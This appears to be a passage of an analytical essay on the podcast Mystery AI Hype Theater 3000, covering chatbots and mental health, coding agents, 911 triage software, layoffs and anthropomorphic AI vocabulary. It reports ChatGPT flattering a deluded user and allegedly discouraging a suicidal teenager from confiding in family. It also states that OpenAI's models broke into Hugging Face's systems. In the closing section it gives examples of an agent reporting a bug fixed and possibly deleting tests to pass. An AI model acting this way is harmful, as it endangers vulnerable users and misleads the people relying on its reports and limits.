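In episode 62, in August 2025, the hosts returned to the subject with Maggie Harrison Dupré, a Futurism journalist who reports on people losing touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. Dupré told Moe (2025), in *Depresh Mode Ep. 227 Maggie Harrison Dupre*, that she had read thousands of pages of transcripts. Many of these obsessive relationships began with a harmless question. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported one such case in the *New York Times*. A Toronto recruiter asked ChatGPT about pi and spent some 300 hours over three weeks believing he had discovered a new kind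 of mathematics. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

Two features of chatbots help explain this. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the models learn to flatter. Each reply also depends on the conversation so far, so a delusion built up over a hundred pages becomes part of the text the model continues. A therapist, by contrast, sees the patient for an hour at a time and, after a break between sessions, may notice that something has changed.

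The worst cases involve deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. That October, the company estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure shows that many people were using a general-purpose product for crisis care, though no one had tested it for that. It doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped, because any group as large as its user base includes many people in despair.

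The best evidence on the other side comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth built for treatment. In an interview with Moe in *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health*, project leader Nicholas Jacobson argues that it provides legitimate care. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues, studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms among the participants with depression who used Therabot had fallen by 51% on average, much more than in the control group.

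That effect is large enough that it isn't reasonable to respond that a text generator can't help anyone. But the control group was again a waiting list, and researchers monitored the conversations so they could step in if someone was in danger. The trial therefore supports offering a purpose-built, supervised chatbot to people who would otherwise get no treatment. It doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist or that ChatGPT is safe. ChatGPT's failures also don't show that Therabot is dangerous.

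Zeavin worried that people who can't afford a therapist would be left with a chatbot. On another episode, Stanford professor Roxana Daneshjou raised the prospect of a similar two-tier system for diagnosis. The lower tier may still be an improvement for someone with no care at all. But an insurer or a charity could cite a comparison between a chatbot and a waiting list to justify cutting human staff.

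Zeavin's objection about consent applies even when the software helps. Koko, an online peer-support service, let its volunteers send messages drafted by GPT-3. Its founder said in defence that people knew, but by Bender's account he meant the volunteers, not the people asking for help. Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people by text message, shared anonymised conversations with Loris AI, a for-profit spin-off that built customer-service software. Zeavin said that such companies adopt the ethics of data handling and forget the stricter ethics of mental health care.

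### Coding and agents

The hosts' claims about capability have held up worst in the coding episodes, though they had good reasons for scepticism in 2025. Episode 60, with the security researcher Susanna Cox, was about "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to a chatbot and accepts the code without reading it closely. Such code can run well and still let an attacker in, and a buyer who can't read it has no way to tell. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the results.

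Programmers were also poor judges of how much the tools helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, reported a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This was a good reason to discount programmers' enthusiastic posts about AI that year.

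By May 2026, when the hosts recorded "Beware the 20x Engineer", the models were very different. According to the show notes, the hosts challenged the idea that "you can't deny that they're useful for programming". One artifact they discussed was gstack, a set of instructions that Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to make Claude play the roles in a software team. Another was a set of guidelines for Claude inspired by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which include stating its assumptions and keeping its code simple. People write such rules because models often do the opposite, which is some evidence for the hosts' complaints, but they also write them for tools they use all day.

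METR's later measurements are strong evidence against the hosts' view here. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

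However, a time horizon doesn't measure productivity. At 27 hours the model still fails half the tasks, and someone has to find out which ones. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a developer who gives agents small tasks and accepts that he won't know every line of code as long as he has good ways to check it. He supervises one long-running task while working on another. The post dismisses the fashion for running twenty agents at once, because people can't divide their attention that way. This is a good argument against "20x", but it comes from people who find the tools very useful.

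The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a client would accept an agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

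A critic who called agents useless for most professional work in October 2025 had strong evidence. A year later, the same claim is wrong about a large share of the projects in the test. Most of the work still fell short, which matters to a client who can't tell good work from bad. But the improvement is a problem for the freelancers who used to do these projects, because they could lose more to an agent that does 41% of the work well than to one that does almost none of it well.

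Margaret Mitchell, the guest on episode 54, has an argument against agents that applies even if they are good at the work. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the risk to people increases with the control they hand over to an agent. If an assistant can read someone's email, spend their money and run programs, one mistake or malicious instruction can lead it to do damage in all three areas. Better agents increase the risk in one respect, because people will trust them with more. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

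### Emergency calls

Dispatchers in Seattle have used software from Corti, a Danish company, to help decide which medical calls need a rapid response and which can go to a nurse line. Beekman (2026) revealed in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the fire department had been doing this without the public's knowledge. The report was one of the texts discussed in the episode "State of Emergency", recorded on 29 June.

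Bender and Muldowney (2026) had already explained their objections in *In Seattle, 911 Uses "AI" to Process Your Calls*. For years, Bender had used automatic transcription in emergency services as her nightmare example, and now her own city was doing something similar. Speech software works better for some accents, ages and disabilities than for others, and tends to work best when people are calm. Unless someone has tested it on the full range of possible callers, its mistakes will probably fall most heavily on those whose speech others already look down on.

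Good evidence supports this concern. Allison Koenecke and colleagues, in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), tested five commercial systems and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, so those figures don't show how Corti's software performs in Seattle. The city should measure this and publish the results.

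Bender and Muldowney also object that nobody can meaningfully consent to such a system while calling an ambulance. That is true, but callers don't consent to the dispatcher's paper protocol either. The lack of public review is a stronger complaint. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, made a similar point about disclosure in the lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle's AI use in 911 calls* (2026). The newsletter's subtitle goes too far by raising the question of whether "the LLM" will decide who needs an ambulance, since a dispatcher makes that decision with suggestions from Corti's software.

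It is unclear whether the software has hurt anyone. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) mentions delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit, but the summary is AI-generated, and a lawsuit doesn't prove harm. A nurse line can also delay an ambulance when no software is involved.

The hosts' other artifacts included *The Role of Large Language Models in Emergency Care* (2026), a study presented at an emergency medicine conference. It tested 18 models on medical knowledge and then on simulated emergency department tasks. Microsoft has since produced much more impressive results. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system got 83%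 of very hard cases right, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

This is strong evidence that AI can reason well from medical information, and the hosts' phrase "bullshit generators" is a poor description of a system that beats doctors by such a margin. But a simulated case leaves out several things that determine whether a service works:

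- **Getting the information.** Someone has already examined the patient in a written case and recorded what they found. The medical podcast Code & Cure makes this point about text-only tests, since clinicians' expertise has shaped the charts. A dispatcher has a frightened person on a bad line.
- **The task.** Diagnosis means naming the disease. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs help, usually before anybody knows what is wrong.
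- **The people using it.** Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted those models did so in under 35%, no better than a control group. Users left out important details and overlooked good suggestions.
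- **Whether it changes what happens.** Software can be right without affecting the outcome, if staff would have reached the same decision or have learned to ignore its alarms.

Corti's history illustrates the last point. In 2019, Stig Blomberg and colleagues in Copenhagen ran its software on recordings of past emergency calls, and it recognised 84% of cardiac arrests, against 73% for the dispatchers. They then tested it in a randomised trial on live calls, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). Dispatchers who saw its alerts recognised 93% of the confirmed arrests it had flagged, and those who didn't see them recognised 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about one alert in eight was for a real cardiac arrest.

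The Copenhagen trial shows why Seattle needed a trial of its own. It doesn't show that Seattle's system is useless, because it was about cardiac arrest and Seattle uses the software for a different decision. A Seattle trial could have compared response times and patient outcomes with and without the software, and broken the results down by callers' language and age.

### Are the layoffs really about AI?

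In "Working 9 to Hype", the hosts claim that chief executives who blame layoffs on AI are distracting people from "job discrimination and gig-ification" (replacing steady jobs with piecework). The hosts' two examples are Block's layoffs and the lawsuit by Meta employees.

They are right to distrust the announcements. Investors would rather hear that a company has adopted a revolutionary technology than that it hired too many people. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 10,000 before the layoffs, so overhiring is an obvious alternative explanation. A company may also cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case people lose their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 1.2 million job cuts by American employers in 2025, of which the employers attributed about 55,000 to AI. Even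 if all those attributions were true, AI accounted for under 5% of the total.

Research on the wider labour market has had mixed results. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found essentially no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Friday Roundup* (2026) pointed to research with a similar conclusion, that AI job losses fall mainly on the youngest and least experienced workers.

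Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the American pattern. Brynjolfsson's team tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same company, and the decline remained. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), found that companies adopting AI reduced junior employment mostly by hiring less rather than dismissing more. So the hosts can be right about the layoffs and still miss much of the effect, because companies don't announce that they hired fewer graduates. All three studies also use data from before agents could do a day's work, so their estimates may already be too low.

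The Swedish payments company Klarna fits the hosts' account better than either of their own examples. In 2024 it boasted that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, in a pilot that he compared to Uber. Klarna had oversold the software, and some of the work came back as gig work. But the fact that it came back suggests that whether the tool works matters more than Hanna allowed in 2023. An employer can use a bad tool to frighten employees or as a pretext for a layoff, but if it still needs the work done, it eventually has to pay someone to do it.

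The hosts' preferred remedy is organising at work. "Beware the 20x Engineer" introduced DAIR's Luddite Lab, a project for workers resisting automation, and in October 2026 the hosts interviewed JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who wrote a book on organising in the tech industry. DAIR's list of artifacts for that episode includes a report on how Mark Zuckerberg's plan to replace Meta staff with AI failed. Workers can bargain over a tool without first settling how good it is. The Writers Guild of America did so in 2023, winning a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI but lets writers choose to use it with the studio's consent.

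## Which words for AI come from the show, and how far have they spread?

Bender and Hanna use a set of substitutes for the usual AI vocabulary. Only some of these terms began on the show, and the best known, "stochastic parrot", predates the first stream by about a year and a half.

| Expression | Earliest use found | Whose it is | What the hosts deny with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parrot | 2021 | Bender and her co-authors | That fluent text is evidence of understanding |
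| Scare quotes around "AI" | May 2022, in Bender's case | Other critics used them too | That "AI" names one coherent kind of technology |
| Fresh AI Hell | Around the fourth or fifth episode | The hosts | That the latest AI product is good news |
| Summit of Bullshit Mountain | The show's opening script | The hosts, using an older phrase | That the hype has peaked |
| Mathy maths | July 2023 | The hosts | That "AI" is more than calculation |
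| Synthetic text extruding machine | July 2023, as "extruded" | Bender | That a chatbot understands or informs |
| Doomers and boosters | Before the show | Others | That the two camps are opposites |

"Fresh AI Hell" plays on "What fresh hell is this?", a line people usually credit to Dorothy Parker. "Bullshit Mountain" was Jon Stewart's name for Fox News on *The Daily Show* in 2012. In her part of the opening script, Bender adds a summit, which the hosts keep thinking they have reached before they discover something worse.

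The next two expressions are in the interview with Hendrix. The transcript has Bender saying "the AI or the Matthew Math", almost certainly a mishearing of "mathy math". She also said she had "been starting to call it extruded", which suggests the word was new to her in 2023. Factories extrude pipes and pasta by pushing material through a shaped hole, so the word implies that a chatbot's output has the form of an answer whatever its content. By May 2025 both hosts were using the full phrase. In *The A.I. Con*, an episode of the linguistics podcast Because Language, Hanna said she wouldn't trust "a synthetic text extruding machine" to find research papers.

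The scare quotes around "AI" reflect Bender's argument that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, which she makes in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On Because Language, she warned that people who hear that "AI" makes pictures and helps with programming will assume that the same thing must also be good at whatever a salesman suggests next. In the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), she asked scientists to stop calling their statistical modelling "AI", because the label lent their credibility to Elon Musk and his government cost-cutting team, DOGE. She wasn't the first to object to the term. In March 2022, Emily Tucker of Georgetown Law announced that her centre would stop using it.

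### Which words travelled

"Stochastic parrot" has spread the furthest, but little of that is due to the show. Lynch (2022), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, interviewed Bender about the "stochastic parrots" paper seven months before the first stream. Bender's *Media*, a list of her press coverage, includes a *New York Magazine* profile called "You Are Not a Parrot" and an Italian headline calling ChatGPT just a parrot, both published before the show became available in podcast apps in May 2023. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. When Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck in 2025, the hosts called the event *Parrots vs. Sparks*.

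"Doomers" and "boosters" are also common in the press, but both words are older than the show. Bender and Hanna added the claim that the two groups agree on more than they admit. The Australian magazine Inside Story repeated that claim in its review of their book, with both labels in quotation marks.

"Extrude" has spread less far, mainly among people who already agreed with the hosts. Curmudgucation's *In Praise of Extruding AI* (2025), a post on an education blog, thanks them for an alternative to the usual verbs, which make AI sound alive. Neither "extrude" nor "mathy maths" appears in the headlines in Bender's press list from 2024 to mid-2026. Headlines are a crude test, since editors have little room for a phrase like "synthetic text extruding machine", but these articles quote or interview Bender, so they should be more likely than most to use her vocabulary.

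"Mathy maths", "Fresh AI Hell" and "Bullshit Mountain" seem not to have spread much beyond the show's listeners. Bender and Hanna's collected show notes end with a request to send in "any AI Hell you see", which a listener understands at once.

### Why the hosts care about verbs

Bender's more careful work on language is with Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to anthropomorphic language, meaning words that give human qualities to something that isn't human. They sort it into three main kinds:

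- **Words for thinking or feeling**, such as "understands", "reasoning" and "hallucinates". Even "ignores" belongs here, because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything.
- **Words that make the software the one acting**, as in "ChatGPT helps the students". These hide the people who built it, bought it or chose to use it.
- **Words for communicating**, such as "asked", "told" and "lied". A person who tells you something usually means it and can answer for it later.

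The worry is that a word like "understands" leads readers to infer too much. Someone who understands a contract would normally notice a missing clause, so a reader who hears that a program "understands" contracts may stop checking for missing clauses. "Hallucinates" has a similar problem even though it describes a failure. It suggests a mind that normally perceives the world correctly and has briefly failed to, when the same process produces both true and false sentences.

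The argument dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the hopeful names that researchers gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and then seeing whether he could convince anyone that it understood something. *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* describes a modern version, "glosslighting", in which people benefit from the everyday meaning of a word like "reasoning" and fall back on a narrow technical definition when someone objects.

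Bender and Inie want writers to describe what people use a system to do, and to say what it is "good for" instead of "good at". In June 2026 they published a guide in the podcast's newsletter. They recommend replacing "artificial intelligence" with "probabilistic automation" and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They also object to job titles for AI such as "tutor" and "co-creator". onfocus' *Buttondown on How to talk about AI* reposted that passage, and within a month a Japanese website had published an article on the substitutions. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, adopted the approach after reading an academic paper by Inie, Bender and a colleague, and went further by replacing "AI tools" with "AI products".

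### Does the wording change what people think?

Bender and Inie write that anthropomorphic language "promotes misplaced trust". The experiments so far, including one of their own, give that claim little support.

For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga, Bender and colleagues invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers. Each of 954 participants saw one product in a pair, picked at random, described in human terms and the other in plain terms, and chose which to trust. When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human wording 2,544 times and the one with the plain wording 2,441 times, a difference small enough to be chance.

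The exceptions were recommendation systems and personal assistants, for which people preferred the human wording, and drones, for which they preferred the plain wording in the first of the two studies. When the researchers then swapped the kinds of human wording between products, the preference mostly stayed with the recommenders and assistants, which suggests the product mattered more than the kind of human wording. A weakness of the design was that participants had to choose even if they distrusted both products, and many wrote that they had picked the lesser evil.

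Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided the forced choice. They had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two wordings. For example, what nobody fully understands was how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. On 12 of 13 measures, the combined results favoured little or no difference between the wordings. The result on the remaining measure was inconclusive.

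One of those measures was how much people blamed the AI itself when something went wrong, and anthropomorphic language didn't lead readers in this experiment to shift the blame to it. This matters because the case against such language is partly about accountability. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes the plausible argument that responsibility looks more ambiguous if a system "decided" than if a company configured and deployed it.

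Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change minds. The articles' claims seem to have mattered much more than their verbs.

Neither experiment rules out a slow effect from years of reading about machines that think. Both also tested descriptions, while chatbot users deal with a program that calls itself "I" and answers at any hour. In the 1960s, users credited Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA with empathy because it turned their statements back into questions, not because journalists had told them it cared. Bender and Inie also discuss design, where their case is probably stronger. They cite research in which people expected more competence from "artificial intelligence" than from "decision support systems", so some labels may matter even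 if most verbs don't. But their op-ed states the effect on trust as a fact, although two years earlier they had helped show how hard it is to find.

### One sentence, rewritten

Here is the sort of sentence that appears in technology news:

*When the tests failed, the AI agent realised its mistake, rewrote the code and told the engineer that the bug was fixed.*

By Bender and Inie's rules it becomes something like this:

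*An engineer used probabilistic automation to change a program. When the tests failed, the software generated new code and a message stating that the bug was fixed.*

The second version is better because it makes the engineer responsible for the change, and because "a message stating" makes a reader wonder whether anyone checked, while "told" sounds like a colleague's honest report.

However, "realised its mistake" meant that the program used the failed tests to determine what to change, while the rewrite gives only the order of events. A writer can restore the lost meaning with "used the error messages to generate new code", which is longer but clearer than either version.

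Words about goals are harder to replace. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that describing a system as if it had beliefs and aims is justified when it helps to predict what the system will do. An engineer who hears that an agent is "trying to make the tests pass" can predict that it might delete the tests. The rule about naming the human user can also mislead. OpenAI is responsible for the models that broke into Hugging Face, but "OpenAI used its models to break into Hugging Face" would be false. English has always let machines be the subject of a verb, and nobody who says "the dishwasher flooded the kitchen" thinks it did so on purpose. Bender has used machines as subjects too, describing a summarising program on Because Language as "reading in the text".

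### Is "stochastic parrot" still a good description?

McDermott's advice is awkward for the hosts because "synthetic text extruding machine" isn't a neutral name like G0034. It implies that the program doesn't understand, just as UNDERSTAND implies that it does. Bender and Inie could fairly reply that McDermott put the burden of proof on whoever claims understanding. But that is a reason to withhold the word "understands" until someone shows that it applies, and a name that rules out understanding makes the evidence harder to weigh. "Probabilistic automation" is much better in this respect.

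The phrase "stochastic parrot" also describes older models better than current ones. In May 2025 Bender explained that a chatbot repeatedly answers the question "what is a likely next word?" and added, "That's it." Her description leaves out the later training that current models get on problems with checkable answers.

The text still comes out one piece at a time, so "extruding" describes the mechanism accurately. But a piece of text may now be likely because it tends to lead to working code or a valid proof, even if hardly anyone has written anything similar. "It only predicts text" therefore explains less than it used to.

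Bender answers this kind of objection by saying that people fool themselves. She told Hendrix that critics had called her and Timnit Gebru "capability deniers", and that those critics were looking at plausible text and making sense of it themselves. People do that with a moving conversation, but not with a computer-checked proof. Sam Altman tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (Horgan, 2026) summarises Bender and Hanna's view that this sort of talk praises machines by belittling people. They are right that the tweet isn't an argument, because even if human thought involves a lot of prediction, it doesn't follow that every predictor thinks.

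Some critics of the "stochastic parrots" metaphor are not AI enthusiasts. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, estimated that year that AI would add less than 1% to American productivity over a decade. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Sports Are About Bodies, Not Bots* (2026) links to a Fortune post about his rejection of the metaphor, which the hosts filed under Fresh AI Hell. His record makes it difficult to treat every objection to the metaphor as boosterism, since someone can think it describes the technology badly and also think companies wildly oversell that technology.

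### Talking to people who find the tools useful

Hedvig Skirgård, a linguist and co-host of Because Language, told Bender and Hanna that she used chatbots to check her code for errors and to find papers from outside her usual circle, and that she could check the results herself. Bender agreed that it was good to have a specific, verifiable use, but said a reference librarian would be better for finding papers. Hanna added that a chatbot would reproduce existing biases about whose work gets cited. On code, Bender warned that chatbots invent names of software packages, and that attackers then publish malware under those names. Skirgård had seen ChatGPT invent functions. She agreed about librarians but said the chatbot had shown her work she didn't know.

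These answers were useful without the word "extruding". Someone in Skirgård's position knows that the tool sometimes helps, so she is likely to trust a speaker less for using a name that implies it can't. Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom Willison (2025) quotes, defends the opposite habit of thinking of AI as "an alien person". He says this makes AI easiest to work with, though he accepts that the analogy is imperfect and carries risks. It may help someone who is writing a prompt but be bad for someone who is lonely.

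Blix and Glimmer, who also criticize the industry, worry in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that describing AI as hype or a con is inadequate when officials are revoking people's visas over speech that AI tools flagged. "Mathy maths" has the same drawback because it makes the software sound too silly to be dangerous.

At Bender's talk at the Stevens Institute of Technology in April 2026, a librarian who liked her point about language asked for a more descriptive name for "data centers". Bender couldn't think of one on the spot. Horgan later offered "Job-Annihilating Black Holes" and "Heat-Wave-Inducing Plagiarism Factories". When he asked what hope there was of slowing AI down, Bender pointed to the communities opposing data centers, and that November some voters rejected the centers.
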